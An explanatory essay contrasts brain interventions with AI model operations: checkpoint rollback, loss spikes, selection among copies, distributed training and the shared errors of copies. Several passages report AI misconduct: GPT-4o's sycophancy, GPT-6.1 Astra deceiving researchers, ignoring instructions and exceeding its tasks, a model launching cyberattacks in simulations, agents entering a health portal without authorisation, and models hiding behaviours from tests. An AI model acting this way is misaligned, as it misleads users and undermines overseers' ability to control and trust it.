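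In a 2017 review, Hoshiba and colleagues report that the training remodelled about 15% of spines in roughly a sixth of the neurons in one upper layer of the cortex, and about 5% of spines in somewhat under a quarter of the neurons in a deeper layer. The University of North Carolina's *Erasing memories of mice with a beam of light* gives a figure of about 100 labelled spines in each neuron involved. When the experimenters shone blue light on the motor cortex, the mice lost the skill they had gained, and those that had improved most lost the most. Control mice without the protein kept their skill. Shrinking spines that had grown during a different movement task did not affect performance on the rod either.

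In neural-network terms, the protein marks which weights changed during fine-tuning, though not by how much. Shrinking those synapses is roughly equivalent to subtracting a task vector. But the light can only shrink spines, and *Neuronal Activity at Synapse Resolution* notes that the damage is irreversible. The mice could only train again, which strengthened many of the same spines.

The method also works only for a limited time after training. *The Role of Rac GTPase in Dendritic Spine Morphogenesis and Memory* reports that light disrupted the skill immediately after training or a day later, but not two days later. The experimenters think this is because the protein by then marked spines that had grown for other reasons. The region to target can also change from day to day. In *Stepwise synaptic plasticity events drive the early phase of memory consolidation*, Goto, Bota and colleagues (2021)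 erased recent synaptic strengthening at chosen times. They found that a new memory depends first on changes in the hippocampus, during learning and during sleep that day, and then on changes in part of the cortex during sleep on the second day.

All these experiments required preparation before the animal learned anything. Rollback does too, since an engineer can only return to a checkpoint that was saved. But a checkpoint takes minutes to write and covers everything the network has learned, while preparing these animals required surgery and covered one pathway or one patch of cortex.

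### Coarse adjustment in people

Doctors don't use these methods to remove a particular memory from a patient. Their usual treatments are much less specific and often help even when nobody fully understands why.

A drug that enters the brain from the blood reaches almost all of it, and acts wherever its target molecules are present. Some drugs for Parkinson's disease imitate dopamine, a chemical that neurons use to signal. They make movement easier, but in some patients they also cause compulsive gambling or shopping, because dopamine is involved in reward as well as movement. These urges usually fade when the doctor lowers the dose. But long-term use of antipsychotic drugs can cause involuntary movements that sometimes continue after the patient stops taking the drugs.

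Stopping a drug doesn't necessarily return the brain to its earlier state, and the lasting effects can be useful. Ketamine relieves some people's depression for days, although most of the drug leaves the body much sooner. In stressed mice, continued recovery depends on dendritic spines that grow back after the dose, according to the review *Dendritic Spine Plasticity*.

Deep brain stimulation is easier to adjust. A surgeon places thin electrodes deep in the brain and connects them to a battery-powered device, usually in the chest. The pulses can reduce tremor in patients with Parkinson's disease, but the tremor often returns within minutes when a clinician turns the device off. The clinician can change the strength and frequency of the pulses and choose which electrode contacts to use. But the current spreads over a few millimetres and affects many thousands of cells and passing fibres, so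 it can slur speech or alter mood. The surgery can also cause bleeding or infection, which turning off the current doesn't undo.

Electroconvulsive therapy is the coarsest of these treatments. Doctors put the patient under general anaesthesia and pass a current through the head to cause a brief seizure, typically six to twelve times over several weeks. It is one of the most effective treatments for severe depression, though researchers still disagree about how it works. Many patients lose some memories from the weeks or months before treatment, and some never recover them. The depression often returns unless the patient has further treatment.

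A clinician who adjusts a dose or a pulse strength is searching for a good setting, much as Ilharco and colleagues searched for λ. The engineer can try twenty values on twenty copies of the model and throw away the bad ones, but the clinician has to try them one after another on the same patient. The patient's brain and illness change in the meantime, and the patient suffers any harm the trials cause.

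### Joining two minds

No medical procedure merges brains, but Sotala and Harri Valpola proposed a way to do it in 2012. As Sotala summarises their argument, researchers were already working on prostheses for the hippocampus and the cerebellum. A later step could be an "exocortex", an implant that connects to the brain and gradually takes over functions of the cortex. People with such implants might link them and exchange thoughts directly, or connect so closely that they more or less became a single mind.

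Sotala and Valpola compared the extreme case, joining two brains into one mind, to reversing a split-brain operation. Surgeons do this operation to treat severe epilepsy, cutting the corpus callosum, a bundle of some 200 million fibres between the two halves of the brain. Afterwards, each half can respond to things the other hasn't seen. If a single mind normally depends on the connection between two halves of a brain, a good enough connection between two brains might also produce a single mind.

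The comparison leaves out that the two halves of a brain develop together from the start. Two adult brains would have to learn what each other's signals mean, perhaps over years. They would also need a very large connection. By Zanichelli and colleagues' figures, high-density electrodes can record several thousand neurons at once, while the corpus callosum has tens of thousands of times as many fibres. An exocortex would have to send signals as well as receive them, and keep working safely in the body for a long time.

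Even if two brains could be connected, the result would differ from a merged model. Both brains would remain at full size, with new connections between them, whereas averaging combines two models' weights into one network. Fly brains are similar enough that researchers can match many neurons between individuals, so someone could average two fly connectomes. But the average would describe a typical fly, and nobody has shown that it would retain what both flies had learned.

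### Differences of kind and of degree

Every whole-model operation starts from the exact weights, and nobody can read the equivalent numbers from a living brain. This is a difference of kind, at least with present methods, but it is less clear whether it will always be one. Zanichelli and colleagues treat the amount of detail needed for a faithful emulation as an open empirical question. If Hinton is right that brains exploit the quirks of their own hardware, even a very detailed read-out might not work on any other hardware.

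Another difference in kind is that a brain can't be copied, which affects how people do experiments. Hayashi-Takagi's team couldn't both treat a trained mouse and leave it untreated, so they needed separate control mice. Because individual mice differ, the team had to compare groups. An engineer can load the same model file twice, change one thing in one copy, and attribute any difference in the weights to that change.

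Interventions on brains vary in how precise and reversible they are. Clinicians can already turn deep brain stimulation up and down, and Nabavi and colleagues weakened and restored a single memory. Engineers have far more control over neural networks because they can set any weight to any value, though they still have to find out which values work. Better implants and more selective drugs could narrow this gap further without anyone reading out a whole brain.

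## Does restoring an earlier version undo a fault?

Restoring a checkpoint returns every weight to its exact earlier value. Engineers do this during training, when a machine breaks or the loss suddenly jumps, and sometimes after release, when a new version of a model behaves worse than the old one. Restoring undoes everything training did to the weights after the save, but any fault that was already there remains, and whatever caused the trouble may cause it again.

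### What a training checkpoint holds

Most developers of language models use a training rule called Adam, or a close variant, which relies on more than the current weights. For each weight, it uses the gradient, meaning how steeply the loss would change if that weight changed. Adam keeps a running average m of recent gradients and a running average v of their squares, and changes the weight by

Δθ = −η × m / √v

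The learning rate η (eta) sets the general size of the steps. If a weight's gradients keep changing sign, they cancel out in m and the weight barely moves. If they keep the same sign, the weight moves by about η each step.

Resuming from the weights alone loses these averages. Adam then has only one gradient to use on the first batch, so m/√v is 1 or −1 and every weight moves by the full η, however unreliable its gradient. *LLMTailor* (2026) warns that leaving the averages out of a checkpoint can cause large loss spikes when training resumes. With care, training can resume without them. The K2 Team deliberately discarded them when it changed the training data partway through pre-training its largest model, then raised the learning rate from near zero over 1,000 steps.

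The extra data make a training checkpoint much larger than the finished model. *TierCheck* (2026), a paper on saving large models efficiently, counts 14 bytes per weight:

| Part of the checkpoint | Bytes per weight | For a trillion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Weights at 16-bit precision, for running the model | 2 | 2 TB |
| The same weights at 32-bit precision | 4 | 4 TB |
| Running average of gradients | 4 | 4 TB |
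| Running average of squared gradients | 4 | 4 TB |
| Total | 14 | 14 TB |

The 32-bit copy is there because training steps are tiny. In the 16-bit format that most developers use, the next number above 1 is about 1.008, so adding a step of 0.0001 to a weight of 1 would leave it at 1 after rounding. Newer methods store the same information more compactly. *FlashOptim* (Gonzalez Ortiz, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cuts checkpoint size by more than half.

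At 14 bytes per weight, one checkpoint of the largest K2-Horizon model would take up about 5.3 TB. The team saved one roughly every 250 steps, which over 450,000 steps of pre-training comes to 1,800 checkpoints and more than 9,000 TB. It therefore deleted most of them during training and usually kept one every 5,000 steps.

### How often to save

Saving often takes time away from training, but saving rarely means repeating more work after each failure. Suppose each save stops training for a time s, failures come M apart on average, and the interval between saves is T. Saving then takes up a fraction s/T of the time. A failure comes on average halfway through an interval, so it costs T/2 of repeated work, or a fraction T/(2M) of the time. The sum of the two fractions is smallest when they are equal, which gives

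T = √(2 × s × M)

John Young published this rule in 1974. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024) reports that engineers have used it ever since.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions during 54 days of training Meta's largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, or one every 167 minutes on average. If each save had stopped training for two minutes, the best interval between saves would have been √(2 × 2 × 167), or about 26 minutes.

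The two-minute save time is an assumption, and probably too long. With saves that slow, saving and repeated work would take up about 15% of the time even at the best interval. Meta reports that more than 90% of the time went to useful training, so by Young's formula its saves must have paused training for less than a minute. With a ten-second pause, the best interval would be seven or eight minutes, and about 4.5% of the time would be lost.

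The exact interval between saves matters little. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a training run on 504 chips, with a failure about every 56 hours and saves that took 18 to 32 seconds. In one phase, the engineers saved every 81.5 minutes and lost 1.82% of the time, compared with a theoretical minimum of 1.72%.

Young's rule assumes that someone notices a failure at once. That holds for a crashed machine, but a fault in what the model has learned may go unnoticed for weeks. How far back the checkpoints go then matters more than how often the engineers saved them.

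### Loss spikes

After a hardware failure, the last checkpoint is usually intact. A loss spike is harder to undo, because its cause may already be in the weights. The Chinese company Ant Group distinguishes two kinds of spike in its report on the Ling models, *Every FLOP Counts* (Ling Team, 2025). Narrow spikes end within a few steps and do little harm, while wide ones last longer and can lower a model's test scores almost to chance.

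Narrow spikes often need no treatment. *BioMatrix* (2026), which describes a model for biological data, compared checkpoints from before and after each prominent spike on data kept out of training. The losses were about the same, so rolling back would have gained nothing.

Google's engineers saw about 20 spikes in the loss while training PaLM, a language model with 540 billion weights that they described in 2022. According to *COPUS* (2026), they went back to a checkpoint from about 100 steps before the spike and skipped the data that had triggered it. Training on the same batches from a different checkpoint produced no spike, so the spikes required both particular data and a particular state of the weights.

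The Ling Team's training program skips an update when the loss jumps. The harmful change never reaches the weights, so there is no need to go back to an earlier checkpoint. The program puts the same data back at a random point later in training, and if the spike persists on the retry, it lowers the learning rate for that step. With this method and some other stabilising measures, the team trained a model of 290 billion weights without any wide spikes.

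*Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (ByteDance Seed, 2025) describes restarting training from an average of checkpoints. The researchers deliberately made a small model unstable by setting a very high learning rate, and waited for the loss to jump and stay high. They then averaged three checkpoints from before the collapse and resumed from the result. Training passed the point where the first run had collapsed and continued normally. Averaging may help by smoothing out the peculiarities of individual checkpoints. However, the researchers compared the restart only with the original failed run, so restarting from one of the three checkpoints might have worked too.

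*K2-Horizon* gives the most detailed record of rollbacks. For the largest model, a monitoring program checked the loss every half hour. If the loss had stayed high for ten steps in a row and gone very high in at least one of them, the program restarted training from the last checkpoint before the loss rose. Engineers could also roll back further by hand. Pre-training included 40 rollbacks to a checkpoint earlier than the latest one, 35 of them after a loss spike. The longest discarded 4,217 steps, or about 140 billion tokens.

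Some of these rollbacks worked the first time. In one case, the loss began to rise from about 0.9 at step 84,114 and reached 5.4. The team resumed training from step 82,001, and the loss did not rise when training passed through the same steps again.

Later in the same phase, the loss jumped from 0.9 to about 18 near step 199,555. The team resumed from the checkpoint at step 199,500, and the loss spiked again. Of ten attempts from that checkpoint, six reached step 199,538, and five of those spiked within the next few steps. Training got past this point only after the team went back to step 196,000. New spikes then appeared a few hundred steps further on. Near step 200,520, the program resumed from the same checkpoint more than 40 times before a rollback to step 200,000 got training past the spikes.

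The repeated failures suggest that the checkpoint at step 199,500 already contained most of what caused the spike, although the loss had looked normal at that step. Going back another 3,500 steps gave training a chance to reach a slightly different state. The K2 Team chose not to limit repeated restarts because repeated failures from the same checkpoint help an engineer locate the problem.

Researchers still disagree about what causes loss spikes in large training runs, and *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) lists the question as an open problem. But in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) traced one kind, which they call time-bomb spikes, to a fault that builds up long before it shows. The loss falls normally for most of the run, then rises and doesn't recover.

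The fault is in the model's last layer, which gives every possible next token a score. Adam tends to push the average of these scores steadily away from zero. In exact arithmetic this would be harmless, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. But computers store large numbers less finely than small ones, so the differences between scores get lost as the scores grow. In the common 16-bit format, for example, 1.0 and 1.5 are stored as different numbers, but 300.0 and 300.5 are both stored as 300.

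Chen and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the precision of the last layer. Lower precision made the failure happen sooner, and with 32-bit numbers it didn't happen during the experiment. Using a simpler training rule for that layer also prevented it. If someone restored a checkpoint from just before the failure without fixing the cause, the scores would already be large and training would keep increasing them. The team also studied a faster kind of spike and found that skipping the triggering data and restoring Adam's running averages only postponed the next one.

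A checkpoint can be bad even when its loss is normal. When the K2 Team tested one checkpoint of its 3.7-billion-weight model, scores had fallen by about 28 percentage points on a test of general knowledge and by 15 on school mathematics, though there was nothing unusual in the loss. Both scores had recovered by the next checkpoint tested, without any rollback. Restoring the bad checkpoint would have made the model worse.

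### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, sycophantic. The updated model flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains what had changed. The company trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which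 had been limiting sycophancy.

For example, suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, so that training favours honesty. Users prefer flattery, and their ratings score the honest answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If the company adds the two signals together, the flattering answer scores higher, at 1.4 to 1.3.

Before the launch, OpenAI ran its standard automated tests, and the results generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve launches measured sycophancy. It also gave the new version to a small share of users and compared their reactions with those of other users, and they seemed to like it. Such trials rely partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that had helped to cause the problem, so they were unlikely to reveal it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company launched it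 anyway. In a blog post about the incident, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) considered the decision to launch despite the testers' concerns the biggest mistake.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. This was quick because it didn't change the weights, but it only reduced the problem. On Monday, April 28, they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they had to replace the model throughout a very large service without disrupting it.

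Restoring the earlier version removed the entire update, so users also lost any benefit from the changes to memory and data. Engineers had no quick way to remove the sycophancy and keep the rest. The earlier version may also have been sycophantic. People at OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and the company described the restored version only as more balanced.

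Rollback also did not change the training process that had produced the fault. To fix that process, OpenAI had to change how it used feedback from users. It also added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking future launches over such problems, even when other measurements looked good.

### Stopping a model before release

OpenAI made a different decision in September 2026, when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), citing a report in The Wall Street Journal, says the company had planned to launch the model in October. OpenAI expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, particularly on tasks done without human help. But in internal tests the new model disregarded instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks.

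OpenAI confirmed the decision on September 28. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model was better than its predecessors in some respects but fell short in staying within its authorisation and in how it reported its work to users. New Vision published her statement in *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026).

The sycophantic GPT-4o was in general use for several days before OpenAI removed it. OpenAI found the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra in testing, while the older model was still in place, so it had nothing to restore and no customer used the faulty version. It still gave up the faulty version's improvements, as it had with GPT-4o in 2025.

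Staying with the older model, GPT-6 Astra, had its own risks. On the day OpenAI confirmed its decision, the UK government's AI Security Institute published a study of the model, which was already available to the public. In simulations, it carried out cyberattacks of its own accord significantly more often than its predecessors, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Going back one version may therefore not be enough, and each further step back loses more ability.

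### Keeping old versions

Storing an old model is cheap, since a trillion weights at two bytes each fit on an ordinary hard drive. Keeping it available to the public costs far more, because it needs its own share of expensive chips even if few people use it.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users complained, some because they missed the older model's warmer manner, and within days the company restored it for paying subscribers. It did so because people preferred the old version, regardless of how the new one performed on tests. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026. A developer and its users can disagree about which saved version is the good one, and when the weights are not public, as with GPT-4o, the developer decides.

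Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included some users' attachment to particular models, the value of old models for research and the possibility that models have interests. Although the promise doesn't guarantee continued public access, researchers who discover a new kind of fault can use the preserved weights to find out which older models also have it.

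### When going back is enough

To choose the right checkpoint, engineers need to know when a fault entered. If they have a reliable test for the fault, and it stays once it has appeared, they can start by testing the checkpoint halfway through training. If the fault is there, it entered in the first half, and if not, in the second. They then test the middle of that half, and keep halving the range until they find the first faulty checkpoint. For the 267 checkpoints that the Allen Institute for AI published for one model, eight or nine tests would be enough.

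Both conditions can fail. The 28-point drop in the K2 model came and went between checkpoints, and a search of this kind could easily miss it. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy when it needed one, and a model may hide some behaviours from tests. If developers can't tell whether a checkpoint has the fault, they can only restore a much earlier one and hope it predates the fault, and they then lose more of what the model has learned since.

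Some faults come from outside the weights, so restoring an earlier version may not fix them. In August 2025, a misconfiguration on some of Anthropic's servers caused its Claude models to put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Older weights on the same servers could have produced the same errors. ChatGPT's memory feature keeps notes about users outside the model, so restoring the weights doesn't change them. OpenAI found that in some cases these notes made the sycophancy worse.

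Rollback also can't undo what has already happened. Some people may have acted on the sycophantic GPT-4o's advice before OpenAI withdrew it. This limitation is more serious when models act for themselves. In 2026, agents (programs in which a model carries out tasks on its own) running on OpenAI's models entered an Australian government health statistics portal without authorisation. Restoring an earlier checkpoint would not have undone the intrusion. Some of that year's incidents happened during testing, so withholding a model from the public doesn't prevent all such harm.

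A developer also can't recall weights it has published. Anyone who has downloaded a K2-Horizon model can keep using it. If the K2 Team found a dangerous fault, it could publish a corrected version and advise people to switch, but it couldn't make them.

Faults that every useful checkpoint shares are the hardest to fix by rollback. If a model picked up a false belief or a harmful skill early in pre-training, the only checkpoints without it may be from before the model could do anything useful. Developers then have to train the fault away, change the weights in some other way, or start again with different data.

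## Can copies be tested, selected and made to pool what they learn?

Rollback can only return a model to an earlier state, but exact copies can help an owner make a better model. The owner can change each copy slightly, test them all and keep the best, as Shulman proposed for emulations. The owner can also give each copy different data and combine what they learn, which is the basis of Hinton's case for digital minds. Engineers now do both with language models.

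### What selection can gain

The 3.2 standard deviations by which the best of 1,000 copies beats the average are only a lead on the test, and the owner cares about true quality. If scores and quality both follow bell curves and have a correlation of r, then

expected lead in quality = r × expected lead in score

with both leads in standard deviations. At r = 0.5, the best of 1,000 copies is only about 1.6 standard deviations better than average. The rest of its lead on the test is luck, or skill at something the owner doesn't want.

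| Copies tested | Winner's lead in score | Lead in quality, r = 0.9 | Lead in quality, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 4.4 | 2.4 |

Testing 1,000 copies well therefore finds a better copy than testing a million poorly. With r = 0.5, the owner would need more than ten billion copies to get a lead of 3.2 in quality.

If the test is poor only because its scores are noisy, the owner can repeat it. Averaging nine independent tests of each copy would raise r from 0.5 to about 0.87. Testing 1,000 copies nine times each would give a lead of 2.8, compared with 2.4 from testing a million copies once each. Repetition doesn't help if the test consistently rewards the wrong thing, as users' ratings did when they favoured flattery.

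These leads are also measured from the average changed copy, which may be worse than the original because most random changes to a trained network's weights do harm. Suppose the changes lower quality by two standard deviations on average. With r = 0.5, the winner among 1,000 copies would still be about 0.4 standard deviations worse than the original, while a perfect test would find a copy about 1.2 standard deviations better than the original.

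### Population-based training

Engineers can avoid much of this harm by varying how the copies train and letting ordinary training change the weights. Max Jaderberg and colleagues introduced one such method, population-based training, in 2017. Several copies train at once, each with its own settings, such as the learning rate. Periodically, a program tests the copies and replaces the weights of weak ones with those of strong ones. It then changes the replaced copies' settings, for example by multiplying the learning rate by 0.8 or 1.2, and training continues.

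The method helped produce programs that played the video game StarCraft II at grandmaster level, but developers rarely used it on language models. Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026), in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, tried it on eight copies of a model with 4 billion weights. They used reinforcement learning to train the copies to solve logic puzzles, and a program checked the answers.

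The researchers compared the copies on 229 separate puzzles. With so few, chance can easily move a score of 75% by two or three points, so their rule for changing copies was cautious. It left the top three-quarters alone. If a copy in the bottom quarter was somewhat behind the leader, the program changed that copy's settings. If it was far behind, the program also replaced the copy's weights and its training rule's running averages with those of a stronger copy. Replacing weights too often would have made the copies too similar.

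Xu and colleagues compared this with eight separate runs that used the same computing power, and with a version that copied strong models but never changed any settings. The scores below are percentages on 998 puzzles not used for selection. The "best copy" is the one that did best on the selection puzzles.

| | Good initial settings: average copy | Good initial settings: best copy | Poor initial settings: average copy | Poor initial settings: best copy |
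|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight separate runs | 75.4 | 78.0 | 40.9 | 45.9 |
| Copying only | 77.7 | 77.8 | 70.1 | 70.5 |
| Copying and changing settings | 77.6 | 78.1 | 76.4 | 76.7 |

When the initial settings were good, the full method had almost no advantage for an owner who needs only one model. It reached 78.1%, compared with 78.0% from running eight separate copies and keeping the best. With poor settings, the full method scored 31 points higher than the separate runs, because they improved at first and then got much worse. Selection was most useful when the owner didn't know in advance how to train the model.

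The best settings also changed during training. On a different set of tasks, the researchers trained new copies from the start with the population's final settings held fixed. These copies did better than copies with the original settings, but not as well as the population. In the puzzle experiment, the learning rate had risen early in training and then fallen, which no fixed value can reproduce.

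*Nature-Inspired Population-Based Evolution of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) came closer to Shulman's blind experiments. Its system merges the weights of parent models, makes small random changes, and keeps the offspring that perform best, without computing gradients. In experiments on 12 datasets, using 200 examples of each new task, the largest accuracy gain over the best model in the starting population was 54.8%. The parents were already trained language models, so the result shows that blind search can adapt existing abilities to a task, which is easier than building up new ones over many rounds.

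### Copies that share every step

In data-parallel training, the usual way to train a large model, identical copies of the model each compute the gradient for a different part of a batch of text. The copies average their gradients and all make the same update, so they stay identical. If the parts are equal in size, the average is the gradient for the whole batch, so the result is the same, apart from rounding, as if one machine had processed everything.

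Within a training run, Hinton is right that digital copies can share what they learn by averaging, but they must exchange an enormous amount of data. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates how long it would take to train a model of 671 billion weights this way over home internet connections. Each copy would have to send and receive a 32-bit number for every weight, which takes about eight days at 60 million bits per second. Training would need about 235,000 such exchanges, which would take about 5,000 years.

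Copies can communicate less if they train alone for a while between exchanges. In *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026) trace this approach to federated averaging, a method for data that must stay on separate devices, such as phones. A server sends the current model to the devices, each device takes several training steps on its own data, and the server computes a weighted average of the changes. If every device takes one step on a batch of the same size, the method is equivalent to data-parallel training.

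DiLoCo, which Arthur Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023, adapts the idea to large language models. The name is short for "distributed low-communication". All M copies start from shared weights θ and train separately for H steps, after which copy i has weights θᵢ. The program then averages the M changes θᵢ − θ, as in Hinton's scheme, and uses the average Δ to update the shared weights:

θ_new = θ + ηΔ

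Here η sets how far the shared model moves, and η = 1 gives plain averaging. DiLoCo normally adds momentum, a running total of earlier average changes, which keeps the shared model moving in directions that recur from round to round. All the copies then load θ_new and start the next round.

Each θᵢ − θ is a task vector whose base is the last shared model. Horoi and colleagues point out that, without momentum, every round of DiLoCo merges task vectors with λ = η/M. A long training run repeats this merge many times.

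### What less communication costs

Exchanging changes every H steps cuts total traffic by a factor of H. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) used simulations to estimate the connection speed needed to keep chips computing half the time while training a 10-billion-weight model. Data-parallel training needed about 105 billion bits per second, while DiLoCo with 100 steps between exchanges needed 1.4 billion.

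They also measured how DiLoCo affected quality. They trained each model in the table by both methods on the same amount of text, with 30 steps between exchanges. The percentages show how much higher or lower DiLoCo's final loss was.

| Weights in the model | Data-parallel loss | DiLoCo, 2 copies | DiLoCo, 4 copies | DiLoCo, 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
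| 550 million | 2.653 | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | −0.2% | +0.3% | not given |

Using more copies makes the result worse, but the penalty shrinks as models grow. With four copies, the penalty stopped shrinking between 2.4 and 10 billion weights, although Charles and colleagues predicted the largest model's settings from smaller models instead of tuning them.

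Two copies even beat data-parallel training in the larger models. The benefit seems to come from the occasional momentum step rather than from pooling, because DiLoCo with a single copy did at least as well. Comparing several DiLoCo copies with one is therefore a fairer way to measure how much separation hurts training. By that measure, Epoch AI estimates that going from one copy to eight is like losing a third of the computing power. If the trend continued, 10,000 copies would need about six times as much computing as centralised training to reach the same quality.

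Better ways of combining the changes can reduce this problem. Horoi and colleagues borrowed a merging method that splits the total change in each layer into independent directions and gives them all the same strength, so that a few large ones can't dominate. In tests with up to 128 copies of a small model, it beat DiLoCo by a margin that grew with the number of copies, and it came much closer to matching data-parallel training.

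Broken machines also disrupt training less when copies don't depend on one another at every step. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team (2026) had a central program combine changes from whichever copies were ready, while the others kept working or recovered. The researchers simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, so one failed about every 26 seconds. Training with eight separate copies did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for data-parallel training. Average scores on text tests were almost the same, at 69.8 and 69.7. Without simulated failures, the method matched data-parallel training in models of up to 9 billion weights.

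*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of 72 billion weights, which as of March 2026 was the largest that separate participants had trained together over the internet. Up to 20 participants contributed to each round, each with at least eight powerful chips, and at least 70 took part over the whole run. In each round, the copies trained for 30 steps over 20 minutes, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging their weight changes.

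To make the exchange that fast, each copy sent only the 64 largest changes in every block of 4,096 weights. Each change took 2 bits for its size and 12 for its position, an average of about 0.22 bits per weight instead of the usual 32. Each copy saved what it hadn't sent and added most of it to its next set of changes.

Anyone with suitable hardware could join, so some participants might have sent useless or harmful changes. A checking program applied a sample of contributions to the model and measured whether the loss fell. To catch people who copied others' work, it also checked whether a change helped more on the participant's assigned data than on other data. In effect, the project used these checks to select which changes to pool.

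The model learned from 1.1 trillion tokens. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which Meta had trained on 2 trillion tokens in a data centre. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, it scored 80.6% against 84.3%. The two models used different data, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much training over the internet affects performance. Llama 2 also dates from 2023. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth of the computing used to train the largest models. It expected the difficulty of gathering enough computers to limit such projects more than slow connections would.

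### How long copies can learn apart

Douillard's team found that copies could train separately for up to 500 steps with only a small drop in quality, according to Epoch AI. Charles and colleagues tested gaps of up to 300 steps between exchanges. Beyond very short gaps, longer gaps raised the loss, but less so in larger models. This suggested that large models could exchange changes quite rarely.

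*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) found the opposite pattern with longer gaps. A gap of 1,000 steps made little difference to a model of 160 million weights but noticeably harmed models of 600 million and 1.5 billion. In one set of tests, lengthening the gap from 100 steps to 1,000 raised DiLoCo's perplexity from 18.65 to 28.17. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Charles and colleagues stopped at 300 steps, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other, but their optimism about large models may not hold for much longer gaps.

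Even 1,000 steps is a short separation, about 11 hours at Covenant-72B's pace. At that pace, the year that Hanson's tax and patent specialists spend apart would be almost 800,000 steps. The copies in these experiments also train on different samples of much the same text, so they learn similar things, whereas Hanson's specialists study different subjects. The DiLoCo results therefore support pooling only among copies that do the same job and exchange changes often.

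### Learning from copies at work

Hinton's examples of pooled learning are GPT-4 and Gemini, which learned from huge datasets in planned training runs. Ordinary use doesn't change the weights of copies that answer customers' questions. The developer can collect records of the conversations and train a new version on them, as OpenAI did with users' ratings, but this is ordinary central training on new data.

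Bostrom's hourly synchronisation or Patel's firm could work by averaging weights only if each copy learned on the job. In pre-training, the next token in the text always supplies the right answer, but a copy that drafts a contract may not find out for years, if ever, whether the contract was good. Its weights could also absorb a client's secrets, and averaging would then spread them to copies that work for the client's competitors. Users could deliberately teach a copy something false.

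Federated averaging addresses part of this problem by keeping the original data on each device. Covenant-72B's checks address another part, but they rely on a measure of loss that everyone accepts. A company whose copies do a thousand different jobs would need a good test for each job. Instead, it could let the copies share written notes, which people can read and correct.

### Copies share their faults

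Copies of a model have the same gaps in their knowledge, and a trick that fools one will usually fool the others. This limits how much they can check one another's work. If 15 people each answer 80% of questions correctly and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote will be right 99.6% of the time. If 15 copies of a model answer the same 80% of questions correctly and make the same mistake on the rest, their vote will be right 80% of the time. Voting among copies can correct errors caused by random token choice, but not a false belief they all share.

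Even different models make many of the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave 15 models a multiple-choice test. On questions that several got wrong, those models chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but voting gave no way to tell which model to trust.

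*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 2,485 pairs of models on a wider set of tests. When both models in a typical pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Coming from the same company raised this rate by only about two percentage points. Pairs of more accurate models made the same errors more often, so better models may be less useful for catching each other's mistakes.

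Models can also repeat a mistake consistently. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested four models from two companies on 46 difficult science questions, and all four got six of them wrong. When models from both companies chose the same wrong option, each tended to keep choosing it when asked repeatedly. The sample was too small to establish how common this is, but the result shows why an owner shouldn't treat agreement among copies as proof that an answer is right.

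A copy of a model may be an especially poor reviewer of that model's work. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models accept a wrong answer from another system more readily when it resembles a mistake they would make themselves. An adviser that shares a model's misconceptions therefore misleads it more than one that is wrong equally often but in different ways.

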